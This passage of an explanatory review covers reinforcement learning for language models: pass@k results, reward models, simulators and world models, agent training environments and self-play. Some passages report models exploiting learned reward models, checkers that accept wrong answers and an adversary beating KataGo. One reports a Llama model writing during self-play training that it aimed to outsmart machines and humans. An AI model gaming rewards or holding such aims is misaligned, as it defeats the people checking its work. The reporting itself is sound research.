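The main reply came from ProRL, a longer training programme at NVIDIA that reportedly produced new abilities in areas where the original model was weak. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original did solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the first-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but the original and ProRL models both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. ProRL did have a lasting advantage on a few other tasks.

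The most careful test in mathematics is Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (September 2026). It points out that scores for neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so two curves can easily appear to cross by chance. Yang retested four of the models Yue's team had used. All four fell behind at large k, but only one result was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. One original model hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for the trained version.

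Yang then gave four pairs of models 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training data, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. ProRL and another model with 1.5 billion parameters led their originals by 11 and 8 points at k = 1 but trailed them by about 2 points at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss, though they may have had small losses, which can take thousands of problems to detect.

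The losses came from a small group of problems. The original model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. On 2% to 3% of the problems that the original could solve, the trained model settled on one wrong answer per problem, and it usually failed even when Yang supplied the first part of a correct solution. It did better on most other hard problems, so the training did not simply improve results on easy problems at the expense of hard ones.

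Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, also traced the losses to problems where correct answers are rare, and found a partial remedy. The method keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those problems and sharpens it only where there are enough correct answers to learn from. This improved both pass@1 and results at large k compared with ordinary GRPO. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, any gain in pass@1 must make the model worse at some problem. But the proof assumes that training can only change how often the model uses a fixed set of strategies, and whether that is true is part of the dispute.

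Other results suggest that training can add new ability. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters learned to turn descriptions of programs into conditions that a computer can test. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version had missed, and missed only one that the earlier version had solved. A model trained with ReST-EM had also beaten the original model at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tested.

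Adding a few of a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to just 20 problems near that limit, then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Using a teacher's solutions makes this partly distillation, but 20 examples a round cannot have taught the model much by themselves.

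Making a model more reliable at skills it already has can also let it solve new problems. Suppose a problem has three steps, and a model gets each step right 5% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 8,000 attempts on average, and has about a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 73% of the time.

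Experiments suggest that this training can help models combine skills in new ways. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model then solved 60% to 70% of tasks that combined features in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%. In the 2025 experiments, however, models still failed to find new strategies. The bouncing-object model failed on unfamiliar kinds of motion, and *OMEGA* (2025) found accuracy near zero on most maths problems that required a different approach from the training problems.

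Yue and colleagues seem to be right that ordinary RLVR mostly strengthens what a model can already do, at least for the small models tested this way. Their stronger claim, that the original model sets an upper limit, does not hold in general. A large-k score also does not always reflect a usable ability. If a model finds a certain proof once in a billion attempts before training and once in a thousand afterwards, only the trained model can find it in practice.

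### Tasks without an exact checker

For tasks whose answers a program can't check, such as writing a good essay or giving helpful advice, developers use a reward model, which learns from examples of better and worse answers, or ask a general language model to judge. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its language model compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judges can favour whichever comes first. The team kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

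*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that such judges are slower, less consistent and easier to exploit than a fixed program. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes evidence that agreement with the truth drops sharply once a program can no longer check the reward. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, two independent judges that each pass 5% of wrong answers would both pass only 0.25% of them, so 89% of the accepted answers would be right instead of 29%.

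A rubric makes the judge's task more precise by dividing it into smaller questions. For a summary of a rental contract, it might award three points for the correct notice period, two for the deposit and one for plain language. A clear summary that gives the correct notice period but omits the deposit would score four out of six. But a summary could still get full marks while leaving out important facts the rubric does not mention or adding false claims that no item penalizes.

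Graded scores also cause a problem with the group-relative formula. If a judge gives half the answers 0.80 and the other half 0.82, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half were completely wrong and half completely right. When the answers are about equally good, the model therefore learns mostly from the judge's quirks.

Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs. They had no alternative for general tasks, so they limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

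## Simulated worlds as training grounds

A checker can score a maths answer as soon as the model finishes it, but in tasks such as driving a car or handling a customer's refund, each action changes the situation for the next one. A model needs a simulator to practise such tasks safely and often.

A simulator has to supply a state, a set of permitted actions, the consequence of each action and a reward. In a parking exercise, the state might be the car's position and speed, and the actions might be turning the wheel and pressing the pedals. The simulator works out where the car will be a twentieth of a second later, and gives a reward of 1 if the car stops inside the lines without touching anything. In symbols, it computes

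s′ = T(s, a) and r = R(s, a)

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. It also has to restart from the same state many times, because methods such as GRPO compare several attempts at one task. A real website or a real road rarely allows that.

| Kind of simulator | What determines the consequences | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Equations that people have written | Real friction, wear and delays differ from the simulated ones |
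| Learned world model | A neural network trained on recordings | Small errors build up from frame to frame |
| Simulated workplace | Ordinary software, or a language model imitating it | Tasks and checkers can be faulty or unlike real work |

### Physics engines

At every time step, usually a few milliseconds, a physics engine adds up the forces on each part of a robot, divides by the part's mass to get its acceleration, and updates its speed and position. A GPU can run thousands of copies of this simulation at once. At normal speed, 4,096 simulated robots together collect more than five months of practice in an hour.

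The simulated robot never matches the real one exactly. Suppose a robot learns to push a 1-kilogram box in a simulator where the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Moving the box takes 0.5 × 9.8 = 4.9 newtons, so the robot may learn to push with 5.5 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.6, moving the box takes 5.9 newtons, and the robot's push is too weak.

Engineers vary quantities such as friction at random from one simulated robot to the next, a method called domain randomization. If the floor's coefficient of friction can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a fixed push will be too weak to move a box on some floors and too rough on others. The policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions, has to learn to push harder until the box moves. This strategy also works on a real floor whose friction nobody has measured.

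The best-known test of this method is a robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy only had to move the fingers. It trained entirely in simulation, where the range of cube sizes, friction and other quantities widened whenever the policy performed well across the current range. The real hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 rotations to undo, but in only 20% when it took 26, the hardest case. Both figures come from ten attempts. If every rotation were equally hard, 20% over 26 rotations would mean a 94% success rate for each one, so a small mismatch between simulator and reality can make a long task fail.

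### Learning to simulate from video

Writing equations for everything a camera might see is impractical. A world model instead learns from recordings what usually happens next. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe how their system, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

1. One network learned to compress each video frame into a much shorter list of numbers. A second network received the earlier frames in this form, the player's mouse and keyboard actions, and a version of the next frame with noise added. It learned to remove the noise. After training, it can start from pure noise and produce a next frame that fits the action.
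2. The team extended the second network to predict what a human player would do and when a task would earn a reward.
3. The agent then practised inside the predictor. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose an action, the predictor generated the next frame, and the agent chose again. Training made actions with better predicted results more likely. The game itself was not running.

Later rewards count for less in this training. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.997, and Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so the weight halves about every 11.5 seconds. A diamond that takes 20 minutes to find would count for almost nothing, so the team divided the route to it into shorter tasks, each with its own reward.

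Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them, compared with 11% for an agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated the recordings. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes, a task that takes experienced human players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer also found diamonds, but it learned by playing the game for 100 million steps, or about 58 days at normal speed. Dreamer 4 is far from reliable, but it learned without playing the game, which matters for robots that could break something while practising.

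The predictor also needed few recordings that included the player's actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours included them, it got 85% of the benefit of full action data on one measure of image accuracy and all of the benefit on another. Web videos almost never include a record of the actions, so this result makes them look much more useful as training data.

### How prediction errors build up

Each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small mistake can grow. Dreamer 4 also generates each frame from only the last 9.6 seconds, so a chest that has been out of view for longer may have changed when the player turns back. Earlier world models were much worse. A person who tried 16 tasks inside the simulated game could complete 14 with Dreamer 4 but only five with the large version of Oasis, a rival model. In building tasks, Oasis soon added large structures the player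 had not built.

Hafner's team reduced the build-up of errors by adding a little noise to the past frames when generating new ones, which made the predictor less sensitive to flaws in its own output. They also had the network predict the clean frame directly, because the usual method of predicting the difference between noise and frame left fine errors that accumulated.

Training an agent makes the problem worse, because the agent looks for actions with high predicted rewards, and some of those predictions are too high. For example, suppose 100 plans all have a true value of 0.5, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75, since the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this kind of problem model bias or model exploitation.

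Dreamer 4's training penalizes the agent for straying too far from human play, which limits its search for such errors. The team also trained the predictor on ordinary stretches of play instead of ones selected for success, because otherwise it might have learned that attempts nearly always succeed.

As the agent changes, it reaches situations that are missing from the recordings. A fixed simulator fails most often in these situations, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). The paper describes World-VLA-Loop, a system for robots that adds the updated policy's attempts to the world model's training data. This should help, but it gives up some of the advantage of learning from recordings alone.

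### Genie, SIMA 2 and Waymo

Dreamer 4 simulates one game, while Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, generates many kinds of 3D scenes that a user or an agent can move through. The company has combined it with SIMA 2, a Gemini-based agent that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse.

SIMA 2 first learns from human demonstrations. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it can then improve without more human data in unfamiliar games and newly created Genie worlds. One Gemini model proposes tasks, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. This removes the need to write a checker for every world, but the scores depend on how accurately the model judges the video. Even without practice, SIMA 2 could walk to named places in photorealistic Genie 3 scenes. Google DeepMind demonstrated this with examples and did not measure a success rate.

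*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) announced a successor with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Google DeepMind is also testing it for robotics. A Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, lists serious limits for training. Objects can drift or change, scenes with several agents are hard to simulate accurately, and a session lasts only about a minute, whereas a person needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond in Minecraft.

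Dangerous situations are rare in everyday driving, so a company that runs driverless taxis records few of them. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to produce both camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road and the other vehicles, or giving the car different driving inputs. They can replay a real drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also simulate events that Waymo's cars would almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

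Genie 3 learned from general video, so Waymo's new simulator can show much more than Waymo's own recordings contain. But nobody can easily check whether a simulated elephant moves like a real one, or whether its lidar signal is right. Waymo's announcement contains no measurement of how much the simulator has improved the company's driving system.

### Simulated workplaces for language agents

A language agent's actions are mostly text, such as commands, searches and messages, so its simulator can be ordinary software. The difficulty lies in producing enough different tasks, each with a reliable checker. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek assembled about 85,000:

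| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| General tasks with tools | 4,417 | Written by models | Written by models |

The repair tasks come from GitHub, where programmers publish descriptions of bugs along with the changes that fixed them. An agent installs the old version of the software and runs its tests before and after the human fix. DeepSeek accepts the environment only if the fix makes at least one failing test pass without breaking any test that passed before. Each accepted task therefore has a correct answer written by a human, and the tests determine the reward.

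The general tasks have no such history, so an agent builds everything. For trip planning, it first searches the internet for cities, hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores them in a database. It then writes tools, such as one that lists all hotels in a city. Next it writes a simple task, along with one program that solves the task and another that checks solutions. The solving program may use only the tools and its own calculations, so a model with the same tools can find an answer. If the solution fails the check, the agent corrects one of the programs. Once a solution passes, the agent makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools when necessary.

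One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan together and have at least four stars each. The day's attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. A city with 10 hotels, 30 restaurants and 20 attractions has 10 × 30 × 29 × 20 = 174,000 possible plans for one day, but checking a plan takes only a few comparisons. For example, with an 820-yuan hotel, restaurants at 180 and 150 yuan are within the limit, but the plan fails if one of them has 3.9 stars.

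As a final filter, DeepSeek had its model attempt the tasks and kept those that it solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The filter removes impossible tasks, but it also removes many of the hardest. A task that the model solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing. The filter also cannot catch a checker that accepts wrong answers, because a task with such a checker looks easy.

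The remaining tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50, the earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded in 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 in 62%. The finished DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 80.3% on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and 45.9% on MCP-Universe, which tests the use of many outside tools. Its reinforcement learning did not include the environments from either benchmark. DeepSeek's spending on reinforcement learning was already more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

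DeepSeek's more recent pipeline, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has more checks. One agent builds the environment and deletes anything that could give away the solution. Several different agents then attempt the task, and another inspects the environment and their attempts for factual errors, tests that do not match the instructions, and opportunities for reward hacking. Employees also submit cases in which the model failed at real work, and DeepSeek turns them into new environments. These cases are probably especially valuable, because a model that invents tasks from nothing may miss what people need.

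### A language model as the environment

Some environments, such as websites, are hard to copy for training. A live website may change during training, and an agent that deletes an item there cannot always restore it. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system that uses a language model to simulate the environment instead. The agent writes an action, such as clicking on a product. The model reads the task, the earlier steps and some similar past cases, reasons about what would happen, and describes the next page. When the agent finishes, the model decides whether the agent has earned the reward.

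The simulated page is a short list of text and buttons, without the thousands of lines of code behind a real website, so each step takes little compute and the model has fewer details to get wrong. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned its role from published records of agents using the real environments. As few as 10,000 recorded steps were enough for agents to score above 50% on a shopping test.

DreamGym also writes new tasks based on those with the highest variance in reward, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate p. The variance is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds 10% of the time, so tasks of medium difficulty produce the most variations. The success rate on the shopping test fell from 63.9% to 57.3% without task writing, and to 55.8% without the written reasoning before each new page.

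### The market for environments and the case of chip design

Model developers can buy environments as well as build them. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis from an investor's point of view, describes startups that turn engineering work into tasks, tools and scoring rules for training. They sell to large model developers, which pay from their training budgets. The analysis predicts that these startups will earn money sooner than those that design whole chips.

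For a company that sells training environments, the valuable ones are those that require knowledge a model lacks, such as chip design. A trip planner is a poor product because a model can write one. Huxiu points out that most real chip designs stay inside chip companies. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes one response to this shortage, which is to turn real, expert-reviewed semiconductor work into interactive environments and have models generate more tasks from them.

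Training environments can also be built from public designs and free tools. *InCoder-32B* (2026) combined open-source simulation and synthesis programs in one package that takes in RTL code and returns error messages, test results and estimates of area and timing. The package stops before layout, so it misses the delay that the wires add. The paper's claim that the resulting training signals rest on the same criteria that decide whether a design succeeds on real silicon is therefore too strong.

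*SiliconGym* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete environment of this kind, with tasks that range from single modules to whole chips. Its tools can compute exactly how a circuit responds to a given input, but the time they need varies widely. For small modules, compiling, simulating and synthesizing took less than two seconds per answer on average. For Earlgrey, a complete open-source chip, just reaching a rough placement of the parts took 3.7 hours. At that speed, scoring 512 answers, the number in a single training step of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, would take almost 1,900 machine-hours.

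Zhang and colleagues' SiliconGym saves some time by running the tools on each answer as soon as it arrives, while the usual program waits until the model has written all its answers. In a batch of 256 answers, SiliconGym had 245 rewards ready before the model finished writing, and it completed the batch in 90 seconds instead of 115. The time saved matters little for a large chip, where the tools take hours and the writing takes minutes.

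Running many jobs at once can also make the reward wrong. One 23-line circuit drove memory use to 16.4 gigabytes during testing. When four identical copies ran in shared memory, three passed and one failed, because the computer ran out of memory and stopped some of the jobs. A model in training would have received different rewards for the same answer. SiliconGym gives every test a fixed memory limit to prevent this.

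A larger problem is that simulation tests let through circuits that are smaller only because they do something different from the original. Among 508 circuits that had passed simulation, 54 appeared to save more than 5% of the area. Stricter checks rejected 31 of them, and in 24 cases a formal tool found an input for which the circuit gave the wrong output. One audio circuit was 34.9% smaller than the original but differed from it at the 19th step. Of the 23 circuits that were not rejected, only eight were fully proven equivalent to the originals. Another 14 had passed a check limited to 20 steps, which would have missed the audio circuit's error if it had appeared two steps later.

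### Testing whether the skill transfers

To test whether skills transfer from a simulator to the real task, researchers train a model in the simulator, stop the training and measure its success on the real task. They compare the result with the same model's score without simulator training and, ideally, with the score of a model trained on the real task. A rising score inside the simulator is only weak evidence of transfer. If training raises success by 40 points in the simulator but by 10 points in reality, only a quarter of the gain has transferred, and the rest may come from behaviour that works only because the simulator is inaccurate.

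Chen's team made all of these comparisons for DreamGym. They trained three small models with two methods of reinforcement learning and tested them on the shopping test WebShop, the household game ALFWorld and WebArena, a set of realistic websites. These are the averages of their six results on each test, in per cent:

| Practice | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
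|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment only | 80,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
| DreamGym only | None | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

On WebShop, agents trained only in DreamGym did nearly as well as agents trained in the original environment, but on ALFWorld they did clearly worse. Brief further training in the original environment more than made up the difference, using a sixteenth as many steps there as training without DreamGym. The large relative gain on WebArena amounts to about 19 successes instead of 11, since the version used has only 165 tasks. Chen and colleagues write that agents trained purely in DreamGym exceed 30% on WebArena, but the highest score in their table is 14.5%.

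The skills also transferred between similar settings. Agents that had practised shopping did better on WebArena than models trained to imitate recordings from WebArena itself. But agents that had practised on websites did much worse in ALFWorld's simulated homes.

DeepSeek tested its model-written tasks separately from the rest of its training. A model that practised only on these tasks improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and a third test of tool use, while one that practised only on code and web search improved on none of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* plots the gains but does not give the numbers. The comparison suggests that the variety of the environments mattered, not just the amount of practice. But τ²-bench is itself a simulation, with a language model as the customer, so success there does not guarantee success with real customers.

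Zhang and colleagues trained chip-design models with free tools and then scored the same answers with commercial ones. The choice of tool hardly affected whether a circuit was judged correct, and overall scores on VerilogEval differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Savings in area were smaller with the commercial synthesis tools, which already make many of the improvements that the models had learned to make in the RTL code. A university group can therefore train a model to write correct circuits without buying commercial tools, but it needs those tools to find out whether the circuits are really smaller.

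## Self-play, in which a model makes its own opponents and problems

A simulator computes the result of each action, but a system in training also needs opponents or problems. In self-play, the system creates these itself, by playing against its own copies or writing problems to solve. The method has produced programs that play board games far better than any person. Language models have also improved through self-play, but by much less, and in some experiments they got worse again after a few rounds.

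### Why self-play works in board games

Go suits self-play for three reasons. Its rules determine exactly what the board looks like after any move, so the simulator always matches the real game. The rules also decide who has won, so a program cannot earn the reward without winning. Finally, a program can play against a copy of itself, which is always equally strong, so it wins about half its games at every stage of training. A beginner that played only against a champion would lose every game and learn very little, just as a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail.

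In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues at DeepMind describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters and never saw a human game. Its network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate, between −1 and +1, of who will win. Training repeated a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program searched 1,600 continuations. It favoured moves that the network considered probable and moves that had led to good positions so far.
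2. The program played both sides of the game, mostly choosing the moves it had searched most. It stored each position, the share of the search that went to each move, and the winner.
3. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the search shares, and its estimates towards the actual results.
4. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%.

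Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing large, the penalty for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, v is the network's estimate, π is the share of the search that went to a move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The sum covers all moves. It is the penalty that a student model minimizes in distillation, but here the teacher is the network's own search.

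Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%. The search finds that the move leads to good positions and uses 960 of its 1,600 continuations to explore it. Training then pushes the network's probability for the move towards that share, 60%, so the next search starts from a better estimate and can look further ahead.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat the strongest earlier version by 89 to 11. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, so it still depended on search after training.

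AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. It dropped the comparison in step 4 and always played against its latest version. After four hours of training on thousands of TPUs, it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. It later won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

### Going in circles

Playing only against the latest copy does not always lead to progress. Suppose version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock. Version 2 learns to beat it by playing paper, version 3 plays scissors, and version 4 plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but version 4 is identical to version 1.

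Training against a pool of past versions prevents this cycling. Suppose version 1 plays rock, version 2 plays paper, and version 3 faces each equally often. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, scissors averages 0 because it beats paper but loses to rock. Paper averages +0.5 because it beats rock and draws with paper, so version 3 plays paper again instead of switching to scissors. As more versions join the pool, overuse of any choice raises the average score of the choice that beats it, and the pool approaches one third of each. No strategy can average above 0 against that mixture. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 used a similar method, playing about 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

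In Go, a stronger player usually beats a weaker one, so cycles are less of a problem, but copies of a model can all share a weakness that none of them exploits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman program that learned by self-play. They report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that the opponent played Go badly but won over 97% of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

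### Self-play on the road

A model can also learn to drive through self-play, with copies of itself as the other drivers, even though driving has no winner. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight GPUs, and each world has up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. One network with six million parameters controls them all.

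The network is rewarded for reaching destinations and penalised for collisions, running red lights and braking too hard. The weights of these rewards and penalties vary at random between drivers, so some are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver is given its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to handle behaviour it cannot predict. This variety serves much the same purpose as a pool of past opponents.

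Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under 10 days. The team puts the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total. The network learns little from ordinary straight-line driving, so the program discarded up to 80% of the recorded moments and kept those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

The network then beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. NuPlan and Waymax use scenarios from recorded traffic. On Waymax, the network's car collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that the network could have avoided only five of these collisions. In most of the others, a car controlled by the benchmark hit the network's car or the scenario began with a collision.

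In Gigaflow itself, a trained driver averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Americans average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison means little because the team had set every simulated driver to prioritise safety and had reduced random disturbances, and all the other drivers ran the same network.

The network has not driven a real car, and it receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Gigaflow did better on a test of realism than several methods that learn from human driving, so this may be less of a problem than it seems. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used open software and a modified training process, and its models did not perform as well as Gigaflow.

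### Language games

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played against itself at noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. It earned +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

The player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so the training program keeps a running average of the results for each role and subtracts it from each new result to get the reward. If the first player averages +0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. The second player then averages −0.4, so a win counts as +1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Without separate averages, the model began leaving its reasoning blank after about 200 training steps.

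Self-play raised the average score of the open model Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of maths and general reasoning. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model reached 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent failed because the model learned to exploit that opponent's patterns of play.

Liu and colleagues think that the model learned general habits, such as calculating expected values. In Kuhn poker, a player may have to bet one chip for a chance to win the three already in the pot, which is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 25%. But poker alone raised the score to 43.4%, although a complete strategy for it covers only 12 situations. Such a small game can hardly contain much mathematics, so it seems more likely that playing it taught the model to use abilities it had acquired in pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already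 fine-tuned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points.

### Rewarding a model for writing problems

In proposer–solver training, one role writes problems and the other solves them. The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer needs a reward for problems that are neither trivial nor impossible.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem, but no reward if s is 0 or 1. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is highest when s is one half.

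| Solve rate | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero therefore gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost always fails, and R-Zero to problems that it solves half the time. The difference is smaller in practice, because the program has to estimate the solve rate from a few attempts. If a problem's true solve rate is 0.1, there is a 43% chance that all eight of eight attempts fail, which makes the reward zero. The expected reward under Absolute Zero's rule is then 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47, slightly less than the 0.50 for a problem with a true rate of one half. The expected reward is highest at a true rate of about 0.26.

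Absolute Zero's problems are about short Python programs. For example, a program might double a number and add 3, so that an input of 4 gives 11. The model may be given the program and asked for the output from 4 or for an input that gives 11, or it may be given several pairs of inputs and outputs and asked to write the program. Python checks each answer by running code. It also computes the right output, so the proposer never has to supply it. Python runs each program twice and rejects those whose output changes.

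The process began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Each time the model wrote a problem about predicting a program's inputs or outputs, it was given some of its earlier problems and had to write a different one. This training raised the average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's maths and programming scores from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Most of the gain was in maths, although every training problem was about code.

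The general version of the same model gained 7.0 points in all. In experiments, its final score was 3.0 points lower when it did not see its earlier problems, and 1.4 points lower when Zhao's team trained it only as a solver, not as a proposer. The second difference is small, equal to about five questions on the AIME competitions, which make up two of the nine tests.

In one unexpected result related to safety, a Llama model wrote in its reasoning during this training that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such training still needs human oversight, even if it doesn't use problems written by people.

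### When the model also decides what is right

R-Zero's problems are ordinary maths questions, and no program can compute the answers. The solver answers each question 10 times, and the most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. The solve rate in the formula is therefore the share of answers that agree with each other, whether or not they are right. (It can never be 0, since the most common answer agrees with itself.)

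Over three rounds of the loop, Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues checked them against answers from Google's Gemini, which also makes mistakes, and found that 71% matched in the first round but only 42% in the fourth.

The reward makes this problem worse because it favours questions on which the solver's answers are evenly split, where a majority vote is least reliable. Answers can also split because a question is ambiguous rather than hard, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. R-Zero keeps only questions with three to seven matching answers. This removes some of the worst questions, but not clear ones on which the solver usually makes the same mistake.

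Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. A version with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter version kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang's team suspects a form of model collapse.

In R-Zero, the proposer and solver are separate models that start as copies. When a single model played both roles, its score peaked after the first round, and only 33% of its labels were right by the third, compared with 49% for separate models. This is a reason for caution about newer systems that add a judge, since a judge that starts from the same model as the solver may well share its mistakes. *J-Zero* (2026) develops a judge together with the challenger and solver, *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) works without a verifier.

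### Correct but useless problems

An exact checker prevents wrong labels, but it cannot ensure that a problem is worth solving. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta insert bugs into real software and repair them:

1. The model explores a software project, finds out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some of them fail.
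2. It removes or weakens tests to hide the bug.
3. A program confirms that the original code passes the tests and the changed code does not. It also restores each changed file separately, and accepts the bug only if each restoration makes at least one more test pass.
4. In its other role, the model receives the damaged project and the missing tests, and tries to repair the code. All the tests must pass.

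Before scoring a repair, the program restores the original test files, so the model gains nothing by altering them. It also deletes the project's history so that the model can't look up the original code there. A failed repair can become a new bug for another attempt, and bugs made this way are more realistic than those made by deleting code.

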